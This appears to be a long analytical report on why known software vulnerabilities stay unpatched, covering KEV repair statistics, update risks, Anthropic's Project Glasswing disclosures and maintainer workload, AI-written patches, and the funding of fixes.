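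Outside scans can't confirm a repair, so Bitsight treats a flaw as closed once it has not seen it for 15 days. Moving an unpatched server behind a firewall would therefore count the same as patching it. The 87 days also understate the wait since disclosure, because Bitsight starts counting when it first detects the flaw, often days or weeks after publication. Bitsight's data on more than a million organisations gave 175 days for KEV flaws. This suggests that organisations with a credit rating patch faster than most, although the 175-day figure is also older.

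*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, so the Qualys and Verizon datasets do not independently confirm each other. Of the three datasets, only Moody's provides a separate check, and it measures something different.

### Whether patching is getting slower

Qualys's headline comparison, from 56% open after a week to 63%, depends on the starting date. It counts from the day CISA added a flaw to its catalog. An appendix to the same report also counts from the day a scanner first found the flaw on a machine, and uses Verizon's November-to-October years:

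| Share of KEV flaws still open | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days after detection | 62% | 64% | 58% | 60% |
| 7 days after CISA's listing | 62% | 71% | 60% | 68% |
| 28 days after listing | 45% | 35% | 27% | 35% |
| 364 days after listing | 18% | 7% | 5% | 9% |

The share of vulnerabilities still open a week after detection has hardly changed. The share still open after a year has halved since 2021–22, though Qualys warns that 2021–22 was unusual because CISA had only just created the catalog. Patching clearly worsened between 2023–24 and 2024–25, when the share still open rose at every stage after the first week (last column).

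Owners closed 480 million cases in that year, up from 285 million, and the median time for finished repairs stayed at 9 days. But the total number of cases rose by 78%, to 527 million, so 47 million were left open. Some of the longer-term growth comes from Qualys covering more organisations, but the load on each organisation also seems to have grown. In Verizon's data, the median number of KEV flaws an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

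Verizon suggests that the first-week figure may be a "speed of light" for traditional patching. Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, told an audience that patching faster is "impossible" at current volumes, and recommended limiting what attackers can reach. Abbasi goes further and writes that no gradual investment in staff, tools or process can close the gap. The data can't establish that, because they record repairs but not each organisation's spending or staff numbers. Qualys's figures for laptops also show that the limit varies greatly with the type of machine.

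Average patching speed may matter less than how many organisations leave flaws open for a long time. Moody's found no clear link between how fast a sector patches on average and how many of its members suffer a breach. Sectors where more organisations had KEV flaws open for at least 45 days had more incidents over the following two years. The correlation doesn't prove that the old flaws caused the breaches, but a causal link is plausible because an attacker needs only one overlooked machine.

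### Why patches wait

Large organisations are more likely to overlook a machine. In an average month of 2025, 78% of the issuers in the top tenth by number of important internet-facing systems had a KEV flaw at least 45 days old, compared with 7% in the bottom tenth. Size alone can produce such a gap, even if large organisations are no more careless. If every owner overlooks one machine in a hundred, an owner with 10 machines has about a 10% chance of overlooking at least one, and an owner with 150 has a 78% chance. Moody's found that organisations with many systems patched about as fast as smaller ones, or faster.

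Many owners don't know what software is inside even the machines they have on record. In *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (The IT Nerd, 2026), Sharon Hagi of Finite State says very few companies with many connected products can list all the components in them. Finite State sells a service that finds such components, but the Equifax breach shows the problem is real.

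Once the owner knows that a machine needs a patch, someone should check that the patch won't break anything. The best recent evidence on how hard this is comes from a survey of 1,300 security leaders in ten countries, which Wakefield Research conducted for Chainguard in September 2026. Chainguard sells secure software components and benefits if patching looks difficult. *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 59% of the leaders at companies with less than $250 million in revenue named difficulty testing patches as a barrier. Nearly all the companies surveyed had at least 500 employees, so the results don't show how common this problem is at clinics with one part-time technician.

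At companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 48% of respondents said patching was too disruptive to operations. Restarting a payment system, for example, stops payments unless a second system can take over. Updates to industrial equipment also need extensive testing, according to NIST guidance that Moody's cites. If a factory can install updates only during a planned shutdown, buying spare equipment may be the only good way to shorten the wait.

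Other owners have to wait for their suppliers. Hagi points out that a fix for a connected device has to go through engineering, testing and certification before the customer can accept it, which takes months. Flaws in software components cause similar delays. For Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a toolkit that programmers build into Java applications, Qualys found that half of the repairs took no more than 49 days, but the average was 266. Forgotten servers, postponed work and application makers who were slow to release a new version probably explain part of that gap.

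Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly every product category it studied, more than half of the machines affected by KEV flaws remained unfixed on average. Developer tools had the highest share, followed by software for running virtual machines and for managing computers remotely, all of which give an intruder a lot of access.

Some owners could patch but decide not to. In the Chainguard survey, 54% of security leaders said their organisation knowingly left high or critical flaws unpatched "at least sometimes". The figure was 66% at the largest companies and 27% at the smallest. Among large companies, 46% said revenue-generating work took priority. A company with thousands of servers could answer "at least sometimes" even if it left only a few flaws unpatched, and the decision can be sensible if the machine is isolated or nobody is attacking the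 flaw. Still, the answers suggest that large companies leave some flaws open because they have other priorities, and more staff or better tools wouldn't necessarily change that.

A shortage of money does not seem to be the main obstacle at these companies either. Seventy per cent of the security leaders said it was easy to get a budget for defences against AI-driven attacks, yet 39% had bought tools they had not rolled out.

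People also tend to overestimate how fast they can patch. In the same survey, 19% said they could patch a newly exploited flaw within a day, and another 51% said one to three days. *Only 9% of Organizations Patch Critical Vulnerabilities in 24 Hours* (Alger, 2026) reports less confident answers from a different survey of more than 900 practitioners. The optimistic answers may be true of the first few important servers in an emergency, but not of whole networks in ordinary weeks, when most KEV flaws are still open after seven days.

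### When an update does the damage

Owners have good reason to be nervous about updates. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty one, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

The CrowdStrike update contained data for recognising attacks and did not patch a vulnerability. Some customers had chosen to receive new versions of the software late, but that setting didn't cover this kind of data, so they got the faulty update immediately. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of machines first and checked the results, the update would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The company has since begun releasing such data gradually.

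In November 2026, a run of outages hit organisations including Microsoft, Apple, several banks and the US National Security Agency (NSA). Sources at Wall Street firms and the NSA blamed updates meant to protect against AI-driven attacks, according to a Washington Sun report relayed in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026). An unnamed congressional official said that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

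Officials have said less on the record than that headline suggests. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the director of national intelligence had attributed the NSA's outage to hurried patching. Homeland Security secretary Markwayne Mullin spoke more vaguely of "new technology" on top of "really old computer systems". *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) also doesn't treat the banks' explanation, which comes only from anonymous sources, as established fact. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the nationwide halt to flights.

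Even so, the risk is likely to grow. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes former security officials who warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause downtime if staff aren't careful. In *'What the hell is going on?'*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws in them.

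Whether testing an update is worth the delay depends on the flaw it fixes, so a rule to install every update immediately could cost more than it saves. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in 500 causes an outage that costs a company $200,000. Installing updates untested then costs an average of $400 each, which two weeks of perfect, free testing would save. If a break-in would cost $5 million, testing is worthwhile only if the delay raises the chance of a break-in by less than 1 in 12,500. For most flaws on internal machines, the added risk is probably lower than that. For a flaw that attackers are already using against internet-facing servers, it is probably much higher, and the company should patch first and accept the occasional outage.

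### Software that updates itself

Browsers and phones avoid much of this delay. Chrome and Firefox download updates in the background and install them when the user restarts the program. Phones do much the same overnight. Companies with managed fleets, meaning large groups of similar computers that one team controls, can send a patch to thousands of laptops and see which ones failed to install it.

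Two flaws in the Qualys data suggest that automatic updating makes patching much faster. Both affected ordinary office computers, and attackers were using both before public disclosure. Follina was a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool, which Microsoft could fix through the normal Windows update system. Organisations took 55 days on average to fix it, and about 4% of affected machines were still vulnerable after a year. The other flaw was in WinRAR, a file compression program with no automatic updater. Organisations took 137 days on average to fix that one, and about 15% of machines were still vulnerable after a year. Automatic updating probably explains much of the gap, though the flaws also differed in how much publicity they received.

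Automatic updating may also explain why owners fixed 12% of KEV cases in 2024–25 before CISA listed the flaw. Qualys describes these repairs as deliberate decisions by well-informed organisations that predicted which flaws attackers would use. Some surely were, but a laptop that automatically installs every update within days would look the same in the data.

This approach works because a single maker controls the software, most installations are similar, and a restart takes a few minutes. The maker can also release an update to a small group first and withdraw it if something breaks. Many servers meet some of these conditions. WordPress already installs minor security releases automatically, but the PHP software underneath it often depends on a hosting company for updates, and attackers found many outdated copies in October 2026. A company that runs two copies of a server can update one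 while the other handles the work, but it has to pay for the second copy and make sure that either can handle the full load.

Automatic updates are poorly suited to a database that a company has modified for twenty years, because its maker can't test an update against those modifications. They are even less suited to an infusion pump, where an unexpected restart could hurt someone. Automatic updates also make the maker's distribution system a valuable target. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, hackers put malicious code into a legitimate update, and thousands of organisations installed it. If a country moved all its servers to automatic updates, they would have fewer old flaws, but one bad release could do more damage.

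### What owners could clear in a year or two

Owners could install most missing patches on supported phones, browsers and office computers within a year, because the makers already deliver them automatically. Owners mainly have to turn updates on, make people restart their devices and find computers that no longer report to the central system. Programs like WinRAR need more work, but owners can often remove them instead of updating them.

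Exploited flaws on supported internet-facing systems also look manageable within that time, because most organisations have few of them. Among the issuers that had any, Moody's found a median of 10 cases, counting each flaw on each machine separately. A company could deal with ten in a few months even if each needed testing and a late-night restart. The quarter of issuers with more than 34 would need longer. Pressure from regulators may help. In Japan, 85% of non-financial companies had a KEV flaw at least 45 days old in an average month, compared with 41% of financial institutions, which have stricter cybersecurity supervision. Moody's thinks older systems at the non-financial companies explain part of the difference.

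Internal servers and network equipment would probably take more than two years to clear completely. In 2024–25 the share of KEV flaws still open fell by only 0.7 percentage points between day 280 and day 364. At that pace, the remaining 9% would take about three years to disappear. At the previous year's pace, the 5% left at that point would have taken about 11 months. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much other work owners have, and the last cases are likely to be the hardest. Qualys attributes these last cases to critical systems, unclear ownership, old designs and limits on when staff may make changes. Assigning an owner to each machine is cheap and could happen quickly, but redesigning a system so that it can restart safely is usually slow.

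Unsupported products and most old medical and industrial equipment fall outside this timetable, since their owners need replacements or isolation more than faster patching.

CISA's new three-day deadlines for federal agencies will soon be a good test of the supposed limit on patching speed. If agencies meet them on servers as well as laptops through 2027, without a rise in outages, then slow patching is mostly due to priorities and organisation, and organisations elsewhere could clear much more than the easy part of their backlogs. If agencies miss the deadlines despite trying, or meet them but keep breaking their own systems, Pinto is probably right that limiting what attackers can reach is a better use of the next two years.

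Outside government, the most useful figure to watch is the share of organisations that have left an exploited flaw unpatched for more than a year. This share is harder to improve than a median repair time, which a company can lower by patching its laptops quickly and ignoring a server that nobody is responsible for.

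## Whether new discoveries refill the backlog faster than it is cleared

A company that finds an owner for every forgotten server and installs every missing patch will get more patches the following month. Whether its backlog shrinks depends on how fast new flaws become known compared with how fast its staff deal with them:

backlog at month's end = backlog at the start + newly known flaws − flaws removed

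Suppose a company has 600 patches to install, receives 100 more each month and can install 150 a month. It will clear the backlog in a year. If AI-driven discovery raises the monthly arrivals to 200 and the company still installs 150, the backlog will grow to 1,200 over the same year.

Software makers have their own backlogs of reported but unfixed flaws. When a maker releases a patch for one, every owner who uses the product has another patch to install, so faster repair by makers lengthens the owners' backlogs until the owners install the patches.

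People who want to clear known flaws early see the rising number of new flaws as a reason to finish the backlog now and keep the extra staff afterwards. Supporters of selective patching take it as proof that nobody can install every patch, and point out that attackers use few of the new flaws. Gaynor and others who want to remove whole classes of flaws think it shows that one-by-one repair can't keep up. Those who put other defences first conclude that every network will always have some unpatched flaws, so they would rather limit what an intruder can reach.

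### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented source of newly discovered flaws. When it began on 7 April 2026, Anthropic promised $100 million in credits for its models and $4 million in donations for open-source security, according to *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Partners with access to Mythos included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Organisations in more than 15 countries joined later, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another access programme and sorted users into three tiers, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026).

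The partners search their own software, while Anthropic scans open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a lot of web traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check most of these results, because partners usually fix their own products without saying who or what found the flaw.

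By the same date, Anthropic's models had flagged 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be as serious as the models had rated them. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them.

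Some accounts mixed up the two efforts. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) said the 10,000 flaws were in open-source projects and compared them with 97 patches, which makes the repair rate look far worse than it was. The 97 patches were for open-source flaws of all severities, out of 1,596 that Anthropic had reported.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports had not yet reached the usual 90-day deadline for making a flaw public. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. The reports were also adding to the load on already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down so they had more time to design patches. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only finished patches, as do the median repair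 times that owners report.

### Reading the ledger

Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard, along with a ledger of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. The May figures come from Anthropic's update and from the dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026). All the figures cover every severity level.

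| Count | 22 May | 2 November | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | Reports sent to maintainers, with or without human review |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | Reported flaws for which Anthropic knows of a released fix |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | The difference between the two rows above |

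In a little over five months, reported flaws rose by about 3,500 and patched flaws by 532. The maintainers' backlog from this one source therefore roughly tripled, even though the share of flaws patched rose from 6% to 12%.

Some of the 4,458 unpatched reports are false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check. Outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs someone had already reported and bugs the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms had also reviewed only about a sixth of all candidates.

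Critics use a much lower figure for fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), another 4,866 entries were for flaws that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed. These add up to 5,083, so the two sides agree almost exactly on the number of reports.

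The ledger and the dashboard show different totals because they count fixes differently. Cornelißen (2026) compared the two in *Glasswing* and found that the ledger's 217 fixes are part of the dashboard's 629. The ledger may lag because Anthropic holds back a flaw's details for weeks after its patch. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in early September, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Maintainers therefore released about 208 fixes in the two months for which VulnCheck counted 15. VulnCheck promotes its own products in these posts, but its main complaint, that reports are piling up much faster than fixes, holds on Anthropic's numbers too.

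The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in the same two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck is also wrong to take the increase as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws before Anthropic reported them. The concern that this happens is still reasonable, because Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report.

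Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust numbers it wouldn't explain. The ledger has addressed part of that complaint. Each of its 7,349 entries has a hash, a digital fingerprint of the flaw's details. Once Anthropic has reported a flaw, the entry also shows its status and severity ratings. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends, and anyone can then check that the published details match the hash. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether a candidate flaw is real.

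Anthropic's Glasswing accounts for a small visible share of newly discovered vulnerabilities. By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks on two of them. If Anthropic stopped scanning, other people and tools would still find most of the new flaws.

### The load on maintainers

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the small team behind curl, recalls in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) that he closed the project's bug bounty programme on 1 February because people kept submitting AI-written junk. Good reports then largely replaced the junk, and in greater numbers. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). Stenberg was working more than ever before, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours.

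If each report takes three hours to check, one report a day takes 21 hours a week, more than half of a full-time job, before anyone fixes anything. A false report can take as long to check as a real one. Stenberg's team spent hours on five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed and found only one vulnerability, of low severity. According to VulnCheck, of 34 later Anthropic reports that curl has published, the team decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

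Other projects have had better experiences. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better. Professional testers also checked 97 findings that Anthropic's scanner had rated high or critical in 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 genuine but already known or found twice, and one invalid.

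Those results don't necessarily conflict with curl's. Outside testers can tell whether a bug is real, but the maintainers know whether an attacker could reach it and whether it matters for their users. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Estimates of the danger based on Claude's ratings alone will therefore be much too high.

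Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic as well. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October. Its new service, OSS Scanner, sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them, which speeds up reporting by moving the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified serious reports, so it does little for a library whose only volunteer maintainer is already behind.

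Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers less time to patch flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will aim to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, instead of 90, unless a patch comes out sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project large numbers of reports. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaws, but a flaw that reaches its deadline without a patch becomes a known vulnerability that users can't fix by updating.

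### Microsoft's thousand-patch months

Large companies can fix flaws much faster than volunteers. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October release contained more fixes than any earlier full year. The previous annual record was 1,261, in 2020. September's release had contained nearly 1,000. November's contained 1,093, which took the year's total past 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier, Microsoft averaged about 100 fixes a month. The company credits AI with finding many of the flaws fixed in these recent releases.

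Microsoft writes each fix once, but every customer has to install it, and many companies test it first. If 10,000 companies each spend 20 hours testing one month's release, they spend 200,000 hours in total. This work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of fixes, because Microsoft bundles many of them into one update. An office worker's laptop restarts once whether the update closes 10 flaws or 500. But a larger bundle changes more code, so it is more likely to break something and harder to investigate when it does.

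The extra fixes have not come with more attacks on new Microsoft flaws. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 Microsoft flaws by 30 November, 4.7 times the 2025 total, but only 21 marked as exploited, compared with 23 in 2025. People who favour selective patching can reasonably cite these figures. Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, warns against reading too much into low numbers of exploited zero-days. He thinks AI is better at working backwards from a patch than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed-source software. If so, these large releases mainly endanger customers who install them late.

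### Whether AI can write the patches too

If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, the obvious response is to have AI fix them too. DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source programs without human help. Together, the systems found 54 of the organisers' planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task.

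At that price, computing costs are unlikely to hold back repair. The contest doesn't establish how useful the patches would be in ordinary projects, because the organisers judged most of them with prepared tests, and a patch can pass a test without removing the underlying flaw.

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. They varied the instructions, and in some runs they let the models check their work and try again. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and left the program's normal behaviour unchanged. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked some ways to exploit a flaw but missed others, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause.

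Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix known flaws. Their six deliberately hard cases don't support so broad a conclusion, since most flaws are simpler and newer models have come out since. According to Anthropic's May update, businesses used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks this went faster than open-source repair because the businesses were fixing their own code and didn't have to persuade a volunteer. It didn't report how many of the patches were correct.

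Even an unreliable tool can save time if checking a patch is much quicker than writing one. Suppose a maintainer needs four hours to write a patch and one hour to check a patch from an AI. If the AI's patch is wrong, she still has to write her own. The AI saves her time on average as long as more than one patch in four is correct. If three in four are correct, her average time per patch falls from four hours to two. But this assumes that she notices every bad patch, and the bad patches that Mierczuk and colleagues describe would be easy to miss.

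There is little public data on how many AI-written patches maintainers accept. Anthropic attaches a suggested patch to a report when its tools can produce one, but its dashboard doesn't separate fixes that used the suggestion from fixes people wrote themselves. Results from Cornelißen's own project are weak evidence that careful preparation helps. The project checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. That figure counts all fixes, whether AI or people wrote them, and Cornelißen has an obvious interest in the comparison with Anthropic.

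None of these tools installs the patch at the clinic or factory that uses the software. Maintainers have released fixes for the 629 flaws that Anthropic counts as patched, but many users may still be running the old versions. For owners who already take months to install updates, automated repair would mostly change a flaw with no patch into one with a patch they haven't installed. This is still an improvement, because owners who install the patch quickly can then protect themselves.

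### A surge or a lasting flood

Some people expect the surge of discoveries to end once AI has found most of the old flaws. Anthropic calls the present an "interim period" and expects developers to eventually catch flaws before releasing their code. Others expect the surge to continue, because programmers keep adding code and each new model finds flaws that the last one missed.

A simple model shows how both could be partly right. Suppose a program contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws, programmers add 10 a month, and researchers find 1% of those present each month. Researchers then find 10 a month, so the number of undiscovered flaws stays at 1,000. If AI lets them find 10% a month, discoveries jump to 100 in the first month and then fall as the old flaws run out. The last column of the table assumes that AI also lets programmers write three times as much code of the same quality, adding 30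 flaws a month.

| Month | Discoveries if programmers add 10 flaws a month | Discoveries if they add 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 13 | 35 | 50 |
| 25 | 17 | 36 |
| Long run | 10 | 30 |

In the long run, researchers find flaws at the rate programmers add them, however good the search is. Better searching causes a temporary surge in discoveries and leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find. After the surge, the amount of repair work depends on the quality and quantity of new code.

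Maintainers who can fix 40 flaws a month would fall behind at first, whether programmers add 10 or 30 new flaws a month. They would catch up after about two and a half years at the lower rate and almost six years at the higher one. If they could fix only 20 a month, they would never catch up at the higher rate. This calculation leaves out new AI models, each of which could start another surge.

It is hard to find good public evidence that AI-found flaws are declining in any codebase. curl comes closest to running out of serious ones. In another passage quoted by Willison, Stenberg says that every flaw found in curl over the last few years has been of low or medium severity, and that the last high-severity one dates from October 2023. But few programs have had as much expert attention, serious flaws were already rare in curl before the AI reports arrived, and the total number of reports was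 still rising in May.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Most of the code was presumably the same in both versions, so the new model found many flaws that the earlier one had missed. Anthropic's candidates also came in faster over time, with about 3,100 more between late May and early September and another 11,800 by early November. That partly reflects more scanning, since the number of projects with reported flaws rose from 281 to 680 between May and November, but the supply shows no sign of running out. Microsoft's drop from October to November is a single month's change and could easily reverse.

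The evidence so far fits a surge in discoveries that has not clearly peaked. It is a weaker guide to the rate of discovery after the surge, which matters more for planning a campaign to clear the backlog. If the rate returns to about the 2025 level, a few years of extra staff and money could bring the backlog down for good. If it settles at several times that level, owners who clear their backlogs and then cut the extra staff will soon have new backlogs.

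Several measurements in 2027 could help show which of the two forecasts is right. For example, Mozilla or another software maker could run the same model on each new release, with the same amount of computing, and publish how many serious flaws it finds. A steep fall over four or five releases would support the surge forecast. The total number of discoveries can't show this, because it rises whenever someone searches harder.

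The age of the faulty code would also help show whether old flaws are running out. Maintainers can usually look up when a programmer added a line. If most serious flaws found late in 2027 are in code less than a year old, the supply of old flaws is running low and most discoveries are coming from new code. Software makers would then gain more from checking code before release than from searching old code again.

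The overlap between separate searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws are left. If one team finds *A* flaws, another finds *B*, and *C* of them are the same, then

total flaws ≈ *A* × *B* / *C*

Suppose two teams search the same program separately and find 80 and 50 flaws. If 40 of the flaws are the same, the program has about 100 in total, with about 10 left to find. If only 5 are the same, it has about 800, with nearly 700 left to find. Teams that use similar models will tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate of what remains too low. The comparison therefore works best between different models or between AI and people.

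Anthropic's count of reported flaws with no known patch, 4,458 in November, is a convenient measure of whether repair is catching up. The count could fall because maintainers fix more flaws, because Anthropic withdraws bad reports or because it sends fewer, so it is more informative alongside the monthly number of new patches. Repair will face a harsher test from February 2027, when the first 30-day deadlines pass and unpatched flaws start to become public.

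## Who would pay and who would coordinate

When those deadlines pass, volunteer maintainers will be rushing to write patches for companies that have never paid them. Clinics and factories will then have to install the patches. Each one pays for the labour and the interruption to its work, but much of the benefit goes to the other organisations on its network and to the people whose records it keeps.

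### Why patches stay uninstalled

Suppose, in an invented example, that a clinic and a laboratory exchange test results over a permanent connection, so an intruder in one network can reach the other. Updating its old systems would cost each organisation $50,000. Each update would cut the expected losses of the organisation that makes it by $30,000, and those of the other organisation by another $30,000. Compared with leaving everything alone, the results are:

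| | Laboratory updates | Laboratory does not update |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic updates** | Each gains $10,000 | Clinic loses $20,000, laboratory gains $30,000 |
| **Clinic does not update** | Clinic gains $30,000, laboratory loses $20,000 | No change |

The clinic is $20,000 better off if it doesn't update, whatever the laboratory does. The same is true for the laboratory, so neither updates, even though they would both gain if they both did.

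Thousands of organisations can't solve this with a contract, as two neighbours could, because they don't know whose network endangers theirs and can't check what the others have installed. A government could change both decisions by paying each organisation slightly more than $20,000 once it has updated, or by fining it that much if it hasn't. The fine is cheaper for taxpayers, but it doesn't help a clinic that doesn't have $50,000.

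This explains only part of the backlog. Many large companies would lose more from a break-in than a repair costs, and a shortage of money doesn't seem to be holding them back. A subsidy for those companies would mostly pay for repairs they could already afford.

Software makers seldom pay when their products fail, because their licences usually exclude or cap liability. Some charge for security updates after normal support ends. Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 in October 2025 and sells businesses up to three more years of updates. The price is $61 per computer for the first year and doubles each year, so a clinic with 50 old computers would pay $21,350 over the three years. Microsoft can fairly argue that old software is expensive to maintain and that customers should move on, but the price is hardest on those least able to replace their computers.

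Most open-source software is free to use, so its maintainers often have no budget. Before the Heartbleed flaw became public, the OpenSSL project received about $2,000 a year in donations, although companies all over the world relied on it. Afterward, technology companies pledged almost $4 million over three years. Any of them could have paid earlier, but it would have been paying for its competitors' security too.

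### What funders pay for now

Several funders already spend money on known flaws or on the software that contains them:

| Funder | Programme | Sum | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Project Glasswing, April 2026 | $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations | Finding flaws and supporting open-source projects |
| Seven technology companies and units | Grants through Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, March 2026 | $12.5 million | Open-source security |
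| German government | Sovereign Tech Agency, since 2022 | More than €23 million by late 2024 | Maintaining open-source software |
| US government | State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, from 2022 | $1 billion over four years | Security at state and local governments |
| US government | ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme, announced in May 2024 | More than $50 million | Research on patching hospital equipment |
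| Craig Newmark Philanthropies | Pledge of September 2024 | $100 million | Protecting infrastructure and educating the public |

The sums in the table aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's credits are worth $100 million at the prices it charges, so they cost the company less than that, and a clinic can't use them to pay a technician. The table omits software makers because they seldom publish what they spend on patching their own products, though they probably spend far more than any sum listed.

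Alpha-Omega is a fund at the Linux Foundation that Microsoft and Google started in 2022 with $5 million. It pays for security staff at organisations such as the Python Software Foundation, where one person can help many projects. Pooling money this way means seven companies don't each hire someone to do the same job, but other companies can still use the improved software without contributing. In *Y2K 2.0* (2026), the technologist Anil Dash called such pledges small beside the sums invested in AI companies, which is true of the $12.5 million pledged.

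The Sovereign Tech Agency pays maintainers for agreed work on software that many others depend on, and has funded curl and PHP. Government funding suits shared code well because a government can pay for something that benefits everyone without worrying about which users contributed. But paying people to maintain PHP doesn't update the old copy on a shop's web server.

ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is trying to make patches easier for hospitals to install. Its UPGRADE programme aims to build software that models a hospital's equipment, finds flaws, and tests repairs on the model before they are installed on real devices. That could reduce the risk of a bad update and the time a device is out of use. But it is a research programme, so hospitals that need to patch in 2027 can't rely on it as their main plan.

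Of the programmes in the table, the state and local grants came closest to paying for installation where staff are scarce. States had to direct at least 80% of the money to local government services. The programme's authority lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November as part of the deal to end a government shutdown, but *Congress Revives State and Local Cyber Grants* (StateTech, 2025) reports that the deal included no new money for grants. The House passed a bill to renew the programme and fund it through 2033, but the bill stalled in the Senate. States were still asking for renewal in September 2026, according to *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026).

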